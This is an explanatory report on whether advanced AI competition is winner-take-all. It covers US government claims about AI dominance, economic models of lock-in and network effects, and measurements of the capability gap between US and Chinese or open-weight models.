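# Is advanced technology winner-take-all, and does dominance set the rules for everyone else?

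## What does the claim say, and who makes it?

The winner-take-all view of technology is the belief that competition in an important new technology has a single winner, who then sets the standards and conditions that everyone else must meet. Economists use "winner-take-all" for a contest in which small differences in performance produce very large differences in reward, so that one competitor gets nearly everything. In the 2020s, politicians and company executives have applied the idea mainly to the rivalry between the United States and China in artificial intelligence (AI). Whether the view is true matters for policy, because a government that accepts it has a reason to put speed ahead of regulation at home and agreements abroad.

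### Official statements

The clearest official version of the claim is in the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), the Trump administration's programme for AI. Three officials signed its introduction: Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser; David Sacks, his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency; and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and acting national security adviser. They wrote that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI because "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards" and will also gain economically and militarily. "Ecosystem" seems to cover everything from chips to models to applications, since they wanted all of these to become the world's "gold standard". They compared the contest to the space race, which they count as an American victory.

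In a statement at the front of the Plan, Donald Trump goes further and calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Technological dominance means a lead so large that others can neither match it soon nor do without the leader's technology. This is a much stronger condition than having the largest ecosystem, because a country with 40 per cent of the world's AI industry could have the largest one while two or three others stayed close enough to catch up.

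The administration has kept the sentence about standards on its websites, with small changes. The ai.gov page *AI Action Plan* refers to "the global standards", without the word "AI", and to security benefits instead of military ones. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an executive order, announced in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), that replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government use. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the order gives his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. The government's si.gov site, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, uses the new term in its version of the sentence: "Whoever builds the largest SI ecosystem will set the global standards". Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people at almost everything,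 but the official "SI" is a new label for AI in general, so the sentence makes the same claim as it did in 2025.

Trump put the idea more bluntly to the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September 2026. "Whoever wins Superintelligence wins," he said, as quoted by Innocent (2026) in *Whoever wins AI race will dominate the world*, and he added that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot". The phrase "dominate the world" comes from the newspaper's headline. In the quoted words, Trump makes a nearly circular claim, without saying what the winner wins. Stan (2026), in *Trump tells the UN that AI is now 'super intelligence'*, found no official White House transcript on the day of the speech and noted that news outlets' versions differ in places. Fox News also carried the central phrase. Trump rejected international supervision of AI in the same speech, according to The New Indian Express'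 *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI* (2026).

The idea predates this administration and is also held outside the United States. In September 2017 Vladimir Putin told Russian students that whoever became the leader in AI would become the ruler of the world, but he also called a monopoly in the field undesirable and promised that Russia would share its knowledge if it took the lead. In July 2017 China's State Council had published a national AI plan that described the technology as a new focus of international competition, called for a Chinese first-mover advantage, and set the goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that the AI race was far from over and that global leadership was still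 open. The Chinese and European statements share the American assumption that there is a race and that the lead is worth having, but they don't claim that only one competitor can win or that the winner sets the rules for everyone.

Private opinion has often followed the official line. In July 2025 The Hill, a Washington news outlet, found that outside observers generally accepted that the race was real and that winning it was important, and compared it with the arms race and the space race. Foreign Affairs' *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a feeling in Washington, Beijing and company boardrooms that technology competition is becoming zero-sum, so that one side's gain is the other's loss. It also describes middle powers and technology companies that expect AI to lead to a world with several centres of power, and finds that no government or company in the race has a clear idea of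 what winning would look like.

### What "winning" can mean

People use "winning" to mean three different things. One is taking the market, so that one country's companies get most of the users and revenue. Rubio had this in mind when he spoke of a world that "continues to run on American technology", in a statement included in the White House's *White House Unveils America's AI Action Plan* (2025).

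The claim also concerns who writes the rules. The diplomacy chapter of the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), reproduced by the policy archive AGORA, lists standards among the things the United States should export, along with hardware and models. It also treats international organisations as places where countries compete for influence, and complains that Chinese companies have tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance there.

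Winning can also mean military superiority. The Plan urges the armed forces to adopt AI aggressively to preserve the country's "global military preeminence", and Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, read the whole document as making AI dominance a foundation of national security. The most extreme version of this idea is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead great enough to let its holder achieve complete world domination.

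These achievements can go together, but they often don't. The company that sells the most cars in Britain doesn't decide which side of the road they drive on. The United States has the world's most powerful air force, but Airbus, a European company, has delivered more airliners than Boeing in recent years. Even the space race, the Plan's own precedent, is an awkward example. American astronauts reached the Moon first, in 1969, but the basic law of outer space is a 1967 treaty that the United States negotiated with the Soviet Union and other governments while the race was still on. So evidence that one company has captured a market is only limited evidence that its home country will write the rules, and even weaker evidence that the country will win wars.

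### Standards, safety rules and conditions of sale

"Standards" is the vaguest word in the official sentence, because it can mean de facto or de jure standards. A de facto standard is a specification that most people follow because most others already use it. For example, typists learned the QWERTY keyboard layout, so manufacturers keep selling it. A de jure standard is a specification adopted by a recognised standards body or written into law. British regulations, for instance, require new household appliances to come with a three-pin plug. A technology leader can create a de facto standard just by selling a lot, but to create a de jure standard it has to persuade a committee or legislature where others also vote.

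Technical standards also differ from other rules that a leader might want to impose. The shape of an electric kettle's plug, for example, is a technical standard that lets the kettle work with the socket. It needs little policing, because customers cannot plug in a kettle that doesn't meet it. The requirement that a kettle must not give its owner an electric shock is a safety rule. Meeting it costs the manufacturer money and doesn't help the kettle work with anything else, so a public authority usually has to enforce it with inspections and penalties. If the manufacturer tells a shop not to resell the kettles abroad, that is a condition of sale. It binds only those who want to buy, and only while the manufacturer can credibly refuse to supply them.

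Rules for AI include technical standards, such as the format in which programs send requests to a model; safety rules, such as a law requiring developers to test a model for dangerous abilities before release; and conditions of sale, such as a chip company's requirement that buyers promise to keep the chips out of a third country. Market leadership helps a good deal in setting formats, and in setting conditions of sale when buyers have nowhere else to go. It gives a company or a state no direct authority over another country's safety law. Whether the leader in AI will "set the standards" therefore depends on which of these rules the speaker means, and the claim is much easier to believe for formats than for law.

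Terms of participation are the conditions a country or firm must accept to buy, use or connect to a technology. For example, a developer who wants to sell an app through Apple's store has to submit it to Apple's review. How much a leader can ask for depends on the other side's outside option, which is what that side gets if it refuses the terms and uses the best alternative. A tenant facing a rent increase has a good outside option if a similar flat next door is available at the old rent, and a poor one if the nearest affordable flat is two hours from work.

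In AI, a country's outside option depends largely on which models it can obtain. A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of ability reached at the time. Most people encounter one as the newest model in a paid chatbot subscription. The developer typically keeps the model on computers it controls and lets customers send requests, so it can also cut a customer off. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run, because its developer has released its parameters, the numbers a model acquires in training. A hospital can run such a model on its own machines without sending patients' records to an outside company, and the developer cannot turn off the hospital's copy.

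The White House recognised in the Plan that open models could become global standards in parts of business and in academic research. That gives a country a way to influence standards without having the most advanced closed model. Caleb Withers, a researcher at the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), judged at the time that Chinese open-weight models were ahead of American ones in both ability and use. His comment appeared in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), a set of expert notes on the Plan.

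### The argument in four steps

The official sentence jumps from the size of an ecosystem straight to control over standards. To get from a lead in a technology to rules that bind everybody else, an argument needs at least these steps:

1. A lead in the technology grows into dominance.
2. Dominance lasts, and it brings economic and military power.
3. That power lets the leader set the rules.
4. Others must comply, because they have no good alternative.

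The conclusion depends on all four steps. Someone who gave each step an 80 per cent chance of being true, if the steps before it are true, should give the whole argument only about a 41 per cent chance (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

A lead grows into dominance only if being ahead makes it easier to get further ahead. In many industries the opposite happens, as competitors copy the leader and avoid its mistakes. The Plan describes an American lead that needs constant effort to maintain. It calls the opportunity America's "to seize, or to lose", and warns in its chapter on infrastructure that American energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China has quickly built out its grid. These warnings are compatible with winner-take-all competition, since a race with one winner can be close until late.

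The step about lasting power claims both that a leading country will keep the best technology and that it will benefit greatly from it. The second claim is easy to overlook. A country can have the best technology for years and gain little if its companies, hospitals and armed forces are slow to use it. The Plan attributes the present bottleneck more to slow adoption, especially in large, established organisations, than to any shortage of models or tools. On that view, a country with somewhat weaker models and faster adoption could end up with more of the economic benefit.

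The Plan's diplomatic chapter is evidence that the administration does not expect dominance to set the rules automatically. If the largest ecosystem set the standards just by being the largest, American officials would have little reason to worry about Chinese influence in the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for communications technology, or in the other bodies the chapter names. A defender of the claim can answer that market share and committee votes reinforce each other. That is plausible, but it makes market size one source of influence among several.

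The claim that others have no good alternative fits worst with the rest of the Plan. The Plan argues for exporting American AI on the grounds that failing to meet foreign demand, "an unforced error" in AGORA's text, would drive countries to America's rivals. That could happen only if the rivals sell something those countries would accept, which means the countries have a reasonably good alternative. Perhaps the alternative is good now but will become worse once a country has built its hospitals, schools and ministries on American systems and would find it expensive to switch. The claim is then a forecast, and its truth depends on what buyers do in the meantime.

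Buyers may well act to protect themselves. Vivek Chilukuri, who directs the technology programme at CNAS, saw a tension between publicly calling for dominance and asking allies to build on American technology. He wrote in CNAS's notes that foreign governments were already anxious about depending on American cloud companies and feared that Washington would use its digital leverage as it had used its leverage in trade. If he is right, telling customers that the winner will set the terms gives them a motive to keep a second supplier.

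### The further conclusion that a state must race

Officials usually draw a practical conclusion when they make the claim. Sacks said that the United States has to win the AI race to remain the leading economic and military power, in a statement quoted in the law firm Katten's *White House Reveals AI Action Plan*. Rubio called winning "non-negotiable". Trump said at the UN that he would not stifle the growth of something bigger than the Industrial Revolution.

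This is a separate inference, because the four steps describe what happens to winners and losers and contain no advice. A state that accepts all four still needs further premises to conclude that it should race. Racing has to improve its chance of winning, which it may not do if the other side speeds up each time it does. Foreign Affairs describes a similar pattern, in which American technology controls push China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly in the Taiwan Strait. The prize also has to outweigh the downsides of hurrying, including accidents that more careful work would have prevented. And there must be no better course, such as an agreement that leaves neither side at the other's mercy.

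The same belief about winners can also support the opposite policy. If the leader in AI would rule the world, every state that doubts it will come first has a strong interest in making sure that nobody does. Putin expressed both ideas in 2017, when he said that the leader in AI would rule the world and then that no one should have a monopoly. Conversely, a government can reject the winner-take-all view and still want to develop AI quickly, for better medicine or faster growth, without caring much whether another country gets there first.

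## When does competition in a technology end with one winner?

Most markets never have a single winner. France has tens of thousands of bakeries, and the biggest can't take over the rest, because a second shop costs about as much to run as the first and people buy their bread close to home. The first step of the winner-take-all argument holds only in a market where a lead tends to grow. Economists know several reasons why that can happen, and these reasons apply to some parts of the AI industry much more than to others.

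### Why a lead can grow

The simplest reason for one company to win is economies of scale, where producing more lowers the cost of each unit. A company that spends £100 million writing a program has to recover £100 from each customer if it has a million of them, but only £1 if it has 100 million. A rival with the same costs but fewer customers can't charge as little without losing money. In most industries the savings run out well before one company is big enough to supply everybody, which is why the world has many carmakers.

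Companies also get better at making things by making them, which economists call learning by doing. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), the economist W. Brian Arthur gives the example of supersonic aircraft, which improved rapidly once designers had experience from flights. The more users a technology has, the more of this experience its makers gain. But it helps the leading company only until rivals gain it too, which they can do by hiring the company's engineers or taking its products apart.

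A network effect exists when a product becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) gives the example of the telephone, whose value to a buyer depends on how many other households and businesses have joined the network. The effect can also be indirect. *Systems Competition and Network Effects* (Katz and Shapiro, 1994) discusses products that people use together, such as hardware and software. For example, players buy the games console with the most games, and studios write games for the console with the most players.

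A network effect is harder for a rival to overcome than a low price, since even an excellent telephone is useless if it can't call anyone. The effect favours a single network, but many companies can supply that network. Vodafone and EE customers can ring each other, so both groups benefit from the whole network. A company gets a growing lead from a network effect only if it can keep its rivals' customers off its network.

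In *The Winner-Take-All Society* (1995), the economists Robert Frank and Philip Cook described how markets that reward people for how they rank against others can become concentrated without network effects. Before recording, a good provincial soprano could fill the local theatre. Once a recording by the world's best soprano sold for the same price as any other, listeners had little reason to buy the second best, whatever other listeners bought. This happens where copies are cheap and customers roughly agree about quality. Frank and Cook also thought that such markets attract too many contestants, because each entrant ignores how it reduces everyone else's chances.

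### Arthur's model of adoption

Arthur's 1983 paper models how a small lead turns into a monopoly. The model became famous after he published a later version as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In the model, two technologies, A and B, compete for users who arrive one at a time in random order. Half the users naturally prefer A and half prefer B, and each user picks one and keeps it.

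In a numerical example from *Path Dependence*, by the economic historian Douglas Puffert, newcomers value the technology they prefer at 10 and the other at 8, plus 0.1 for each person who has already adopted that technology. Suppose A has 50 users and B has 40. Someone who prefers B would get 8 + 5 = 13 from A and 10 + 4 = 14 from B, so they would choose B. If A had 70 users, it would be worth 8 + 7 = 15 to the same person, who would choose it despite preferring B.

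A newcomer who prefers B will still choose A when 8 + 0.1*a* is greater than 10 + 0.1*b*, where *a* and *b* are the numbers of earlier adopters of A and B. This happens when A leads by more than 20. (At exactly 20 the two are equally good, and the newcomer can be assumed to choose B.) Once the lead reaches 21, every newcomer of either type chooses A, so the lead can only grow. This is lock-in, a state in which no single user would gain by switching to a rival technology. B locks in the same way if it gets 21 ahead.

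Until then, each arrival is equally likely to move the lead one step up or down. This random walk is certain to reach 21 in one direction or the other eventually, so one technology must win, but nobody can predict which.

The average time to lock-in can be calculated from the square of the lead. Each new adopter changes a lead of *d* to either *d* + 1 or *d* − 1. The squares of those two numbers average *d*² + 1, so the square of the lead rises by one per adopter on average. Lock-in happens when the lead reaches 21, so it takes an average of 21² = 441 adopters. If each earlier adopter adds only half as much network benefit (0.05), the lead has to exceed 40, and lock-in takes an average of 41² = 1,681 adopters. The contest then lasts almost four times as long, which gives a third technology more time to arrive and replace both.

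In this model, a technology's popularity among newcomers affects its chance of winning more than a head start does. Starting 10 adopters ahead raises technology A's chance from 50 to 74 per cent. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* gives a formula for unequal groups of users, which puts A's chance at about 70 per cent if 51 per cent of newcomers prefer it, and over 98 per cent if 55 per cent do. So luck decides the winner only when the technologies start out almost equally popular.

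The certainty of a single winner also depends on the benefits growing without limit. Arthur pointed out in 1983 that two technologies can share the market if the benefits level off. In the example, suppose that adopters after the tenth add nothing. The network benefit then never exceeds 1, too little to outweigh a preference worth 2, so nobody ever switches. If the benefits level off after 50 adopters instead, an early lock-in is still possible, but A can no longer drive B out once B has 30 users. B's network benefit is then already 3 and A's can't rise above 5. That gap of 2 is not enough to outweigh the preference for B, so people who prefer B will go on choosing it. Dating apps work a bit like this, because you need plenty of users in your town but gain little from another ten million abroad.

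Arthur simplified the model by assuming that nobody owns the technologies or sets their prices, and that newcomers look only at past adoptions. Real buyers also guess which technology will win, which can speed up lock-in because a technology that everyone expects to win attracts buyers for that reason alone.

### Does the best technology win?

Arthur also used the model to show that a market can settle on the worse technology. In another of Puffert's examples, everyone has the same tastes. A is worth 10 at first and gains 0.1 per adopter, while B is worth 4 and gains 0.3. With 90 earlier adopters, A would be worth 19 and B 31. But the first adopter compares 10 with 4 and picks A, which makes A more valuable to the next one, so nobody ever adopts B.

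The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected that someone usually has a reason to prevent this. If a company owned B, it could sell B below cost to early adopters and make the money back later. Companies do think this way. Eric Schmidt, a former executive at Sun Microsystems, said Sun based its launch of the Java programming language on Arthur's ideas, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur*. Puffert answers that the owner has to know in advance that B will turn out better, and with a new technology people often don't know.

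Most of the argument has been about typewriters. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, traced the keyboard to the 1870s, when the inventor Christopher Sholes rearranged the letters to stop his machine's metal arms from jamming. Later typewriters prevented jams in other ways, and some had a more sensible layout. But when touch typing appeared in the late 1880s, its teachers used QWERTY. Offices bought QWERTY machines because typists could use them, which gave more typists a reason to learn the layout. Retraining typists was expensive, but manufacturers could change their keyboards cheaply, so they adopted QWERTY. David concluded that the industry had standardised too early on "the wrong system". His evidence included a 1940s US Navy experiment in which switching to August Dvorak's rival layout supposedly repaid the cost of retraining within ten days.

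Liebowitz and Margolis tracked down the Navy report and found it very weak (*Typing Errors*, Reason, 1996). Fourteen typists who retrained on Dvorak's keyboard improved by 75 per cent, against 28 per cent for 18 typists who had extra practice on QWERTY. But the experimenters measured the groups differently. They averaged the first four tests and the last four only for the QWERTY group, and averaging the first four cut that group's measured improvement by almost half. Dvorak owned the keyboard's patent and was the Navy's leading expert on such studies, and Earle Strong, a later researcher, reported that Dvorak had run the experiment himself. Strong did a more careful study for the US government in the 1950s. His ten typists needed over 25 days of four-hour sessions to regain their old speed on Dvorak's keyboard, and afterwards they improved more slowly than a matched group on QWERTY.

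This seems to show that offices were right not to retrain their typists, but it doesn't explain how QWERTY won. Puffert notes that Liebowitz and Margolis showed that other keyboards did well in typing contests, but never addressed David's main point about who taught touch typing. The ergonomic studies they cite give Dvorak an advantage of 2 to 6 per cent at most, which Puffert contrasts with an estimate of about 10 per cent from the design expert Donald Norman. Kay (2013), in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, goes further than Liebowitz and Margolis and argues that QWERTY and its French and German variants were highly efficient solutions to their users' problems.

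A better example of costly lock-in is the small coal wagon that British railways used until the middle of the twentieth century. Puffert cites the historian Peter Scott's estimate that larger modern wagons would have cut railway operating costs by about 56 per cent. Collieries and other businesses owned many of the wagons, and a railway would have saved little until most of them were replaced. The small wagons disappeared only after the government nationalised both the railways and the mines, which suggests that a bad standard can last for decades but a determined state can remove it.

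For the winner-take-all claim, the quality of the QWERTY keyboard matters less than who owned it. QWERTY won almost completely, but every typewriter manufacturer was free to use it. Several companies that had started with other layouts switched to QWERTY and continued to sell typewriters successfully.

### What keeps several suppliers in a market

In Arthur's model, each adopter chooses once and picks only one technology, but in many markets customers use several suppliers at the same time. A restaurant on three delivery apps can join the smallest while staying on the largest. A new supplier can then grow without first persuading anyone to leave the leader.

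Converters let the users of one system benefit from the users of another. If a word processor can open its rival's files, the rival's users also make that word processor more valuable, so the difference in the two programs' number of users matters much less. Market leaders often resist this by keeping their formats secret or changing them.

When customers' needs vary more, it takes a larger lead to make them choose the more popular technology. If the preference in the model were worth 6 instead of 2, the lead would have to reach 61, and lock-in would take an average of 3,721 adopters. Arthur found that two kinds of cotton-spinning machine shared the market until the 1920s. The ring frame was more efficient, but the mule could handle a wider range of cotton, and manufacturers had access to different qualities. Geography can also prevent a single winner. Puffert describes how railways copied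 the track gauge of the lines they connected to, so regions standardised on different gauges, and Spain's still differs from France's.

Regulation can create a single winner, as when governments require everyone to drive on the same side of the road. It can also help challengers, by letting customers keep their phone numbers when they switch companies or by forcing a large network to open up to competitors. The European Union, for example, has required WhatsApp to connect with rival messaging services that ask.

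### Chips and CUDA

AI chips meet the conditions for a single winner better than any other part of the industry. Nvidia, an American company, designs the graphics processors that most AI developers have relied on, and programmers write software for them with CUDA, a platform Nvidia released in 2007. Programs written directly for CUDA must be converted to run on other companies' chips. Developers write for CUDA because so many people have Nvidia chips, and people buy Nvidia chips because so much software runs on them. This is the hardware-and-software network effect that Katz and Shapiro described. Nvidia also benefits from scale, since designing a chip is a large fixed cost, and from nearly two decades of fixing and extending CUDA.

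Nvidia's prices are consistent with a strong market position. In the financial year that ended in January 2025, it kept about 75 cents of every dollar of revenue after paying the direct costs of its products. CUDA may be one reason, but demand for chips also exceeded supply, and a shortage would raise prices even if customers could easily switch to other chips.

Converters exist here too. Many AI researchers write in PyTorch, a free set of tools that can run the same model on several kinds of chip, and Nvidia's competitor AMD offers software that translates CUDA code. The results can be slower or need a lot of adjustment, which matters much more to a university laboratory than to Google. BCG's *Which Companies Capture Value from AI* forecasts that the largest cloud companies will make $750 billion of capital investments in 2026. Not all of that will go on chips, but saving 1 per cent of it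 would free $7.5 billion, enough to pay thousands of engineers to rewrite software.

The largest customers already use alternatives to Nvidia's chips. Google trained its Gemini models on chips it designed itself, and Anthropic said in 2025 that it used chips from Google and Amazon as well as Nvidia. CUDA therefore locks in small customers more firmly than large ones, but the large ones buy most of the chips. Nvidia's lead is strong but not secure, because a few companies with their own chips could take away much of its business.

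### Models

Training a frontier model has a huge fixed cost, so a developer with more customers spends less on training per customer. But each answer also costs money because it takes computing power, and a developer with twice as many users needs roughly twice as many chips to serve them. AI developers therefore don't benefit from the almost free copying that made a few sopranos rich through recordings.

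Network effects among users are fairly weak. Your chatbot doesn't become much better at translating a letter because your neighbour uses it too. Developers with more users have an advantage because they can learn from what those users ask, but developers can also buy data, hire experts to write examples and train on the answers of other models.

Programmers can often switch between AI models easily, because many model developers accept requests in the format that OpenAI made popular. A company can send difficult questions to an expensive model and routine ones to a cheap one. A company that switches still has to test the new model on its own work and may have to rewrite its instructions, and a hospital or bank may need months to approve a new supplier. Switching will become harder if models take over longer jobs and keep records of how each organisation works.

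Falling prices suggest that older AI abilities quickly become a commodity, a product that many sellers offer in much the same form. Stanford University's *AI Index* for 2025 reported that the price of matching GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, fell from $20 to 7 cents per million tokens (word fragments) between November 2022 and October 2024. But if a slightly better new model helps win a lawsuit or find a drug, customers may pay far more for the best, as Frank and Cook's listeners did. A developer can earn a lot that way, but only while it stays ahead.

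### Applications

The best evidence on consumer chatbots suggests that the market has not been winner-take-all so far. *Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future* compares worldwide app-store data for seven AI assistants from May 2023 to December 2025. ChatGPT had by far the largest share. But when a company launched a major product, the whole category tended to grow, and the leading assistants showed little sign of taking users from one another. Google could pursue a different strategy from OpenAI by building its Gemini assistant into products people already used.

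Sharing the market was unusually easy in this period because millions of people were trying a chatbot for the first time. Competition could get much tougher once most potential customers have one. App-store data also leave out people who use chatbots through a browser or an employer's account. Still, a person can keep several assistants on one phone, while each adopter in Arthur's model can choose only one technology.

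Other applications may have stronger lock-in than chatbots. An assistant inside an office suite can use a company's existing emails and documents, so the company has a reason to buy it from whoever already runs its email. A coding tool has less of this advantage if programmers can open the same files in a competitor's tool. Existing customers may matter more than the quality of the AI in determining which companies win in applications.

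### Four possible market structures

Maximilian Gahntz, a senior fellow at the technology non-profit Mozilla, argues in *Who Wins AI?* (2026) that the structure of the AI market is still unsettled. He sets out four scenarios based on how interchangeable models become and how much capital it takes to build a competitive one.

| Scenario | Interchangeable models? | Capital needed | Who is well placed |
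|---|---|---|---|
| Generic AI | Yes | Low | Makers and distributors of applications |
| Brent Crude AI | Yes | High | Owners of computing infrastructure |
| Specialized Frontiers | Not in specialist fields | Low | Companies with their own data and close ties to an industry |
| Big AI | No | High | A few frontier developers and large technology companies |

Gahntz finds that only one of the four scenarios, Big AI, would justify the very high valuations of the leading developers. Even in that scenario, he expects an oligopoly of a few large sellers rather than a monopoly. Chip and computing suppliers do well in all four scenarios, which fits the stronger lock-in around CUDA.

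The industry at the end of 2026 seems to be somewhere between Brent Crude and Big AI. The cloud companies' spending suggests that capital costs are high, but it is unclear whether customers will keep paying extra for the best models. If they don't, a country could have the leading model developers while most of the profit goes to companies elsewhere in the chain.

### One firm or one country

Even a monopoly in one of these markets might give the company's home country less power than the market share suggests. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, but the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of them, using machines from the Dutch company ASML, the only commercial supplier of the most advanced kind. A company and its government may also want different things. In 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, publicly criticised American restrictions on selling chips to China, where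 Nvidia had many customers.

Borders can also divide a market that would otherwise have one winner. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in mainland China, and Chinese regulators decide which chatbots companies may offer to the public there. In Arthur's model, China and the rest of the world would then be separate groups of adopters, and each could settle on a different technology.

A country can have the largest AI industry without having a dominant company. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are all American, and they compete for the same customers. A foreign buyer who dislikes one company's terms can go to another American company, so the industry's combined share of the world market doesn't let any one of them dictate terms. To use that share as leverage, the American government would have to get the companies to act together, even when each would rather make the sale.

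## Does a lead in AI last?

The winner-take-all argument holds only if a lead lasts. American companies have stayed ahead in AI for years, but rivals have usually matched each of their advances within months. So a country can lead for years without keeping any single ability to itself for long. The value of leading depends on what the leader can do in the months before others catch up.

### Measuring the gap

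The capability gap is the difference in ability between two competitors' best AI systems. Researchers often measure it in months. They take the follower's best model, find the leader's first model that scored at least as well, and count the time between the two release dates.

Epoch AI, a research group, combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Between 2023 and the end of 2025, the highest-scoring model was always from the United States. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months.

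The gap between open-weight and closed models overlaps with the gap between China and the United States, because the best open-weight models are Chinese. The two gaps aren't identical, since some Chinese models are closed and American companies publish weights too. Epoch AI put the average open-weight lag at three months in October 2025 and at four months by May 2026.

Government testers have found somewhat longer lags. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, to be about as capable as GPT-5.2, from December 2025. CAISI scores models with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates question difficulty and model ability together, which lets researchers compare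 models that took partly different tests.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested AI models on 70 short hacking tasks and on attacks against simulated company networks. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched closed models that were four months older on the short tasks and nearly seven months older on the networks. In 2025, AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months.

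AISI warned in July that open models might not repeat the large jump that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April. By the end of the year, an open model had reached that level. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot did about as well on three new networks as an Anthropic model from June.

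The size of a lead also depends on when it is measured. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because no better open model had appeared in the intervening 29 days. The gap grows by a day every day until the follower's next release, when it drops.

| Source | Date | Comparison | Gap |
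|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to 2025 | Chinese and US models, overall | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Open and closed models, overall | 3 months on average |
| CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier, overall | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Open and closed models, overall | 4 months on average |
| AISI | July 2026 | Open and closed models, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
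| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models, overall | 3 months |

Some of the variation comes from the choice of tests. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind in cybersecurity in October. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months in working out how to assemble IKEA furniture from photographs.

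Benchmarks probably make followers look a little closer to the leader than they are. Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K3, was 95 days behind at release by Raschka's measure. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, guessed that it was six months behind, partly because it seemed likely to do better on benchmarks than in practical work. All these comparisons leave out models that companies have built but not released. If the leader keeps its best model private for longer than the follower does, the real gap is larger than the public one.

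### Why a constant gap in months can hide a growing gap in ability

Suppose the leader's best model scores 100 and has been gaining a point a month. A follower at 94 is six months behind. If both gain a point a month for the next year, the leader will be at 112 and the follower at 106, still six months behind.

If the leader now doubles its pace to two points a month, it will reach 124 after a year. A follower that copies every advance six months later will be at 112, where the leader was halfway through the year. It will still be six months behind, but the gap in ability will have doubled to 12 points. A follower that can't speed up will be at 106, a level the leader reached after three months, so it will be nine months behind.

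| After one year | Leader | Follower | Gap in points | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep the old pace | 112 | 106 | 6 | 6 |
| Leader doubles, follower copies six months later | 124 | 112 | 12 | 6 |
| Leader doubles, follower keeps the old pace | 124 | 106 | 18 | 9 |

A gap in months is also slow to show that a leader is pulling away. Even the follower that never speeds up stays exactly six months behind for the first half of the year, because it is still reaching levels that the leader reached at the old pace. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* distinguishes backward-looking gaps like these from forward-looking ones, which measure how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. In the last row of the table, the forward-looking gap is 18 months, twice the backward-looking gap.

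In 2026, a lag of a few months may have come to mean a larger gap in capability than before. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, found that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index, matching a closed model from only 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model had already reached 60. thezvi made the same point about Kimi K3, which was fewer months behind than earlier open models, "but the months are denser now". Epoch AI's averages changed less. Open-weight models trailed by three months and about seven points on its index in October 2025, and by four months and eight points in May 2026.

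### How followers catch up

The easiest way for a rival to catch up is to read what the leader publishes. Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, in a 2017 paper that anyone could use. Leading companies now reveal much less. Fudan University's summary of Stanford's 2026 *AI Index* reports that developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without training code.

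Even when a leader keeps its methods secret, its results show rivals what is possible and which directions to try. After OpenAI released o1, the first model to reason at length before answering, several other developers built reasoning models within months. In biology, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives both examples, but adds that a follower who understood a new method on the day of release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it, while the leader kept advancing.

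Followers also spend less than the leader did, because the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability keeps falling. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that better algorithms make training about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a company with a tenth of the leader's computing power could reach the leader's present level in about 15 months without adding more. Actual lags have been shorter, so something besides better algorithms must also be helping followers catch up.

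Staff take knowledge with them when they change jobs. A researcher who knows which experiments failed at OpenAI can save a new employer from repeating them. But people also move towards the leader, which can often pay more. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports a steep fall in the number of AI researchers moving to the United States. If that continues, these moves will favour the leader less.

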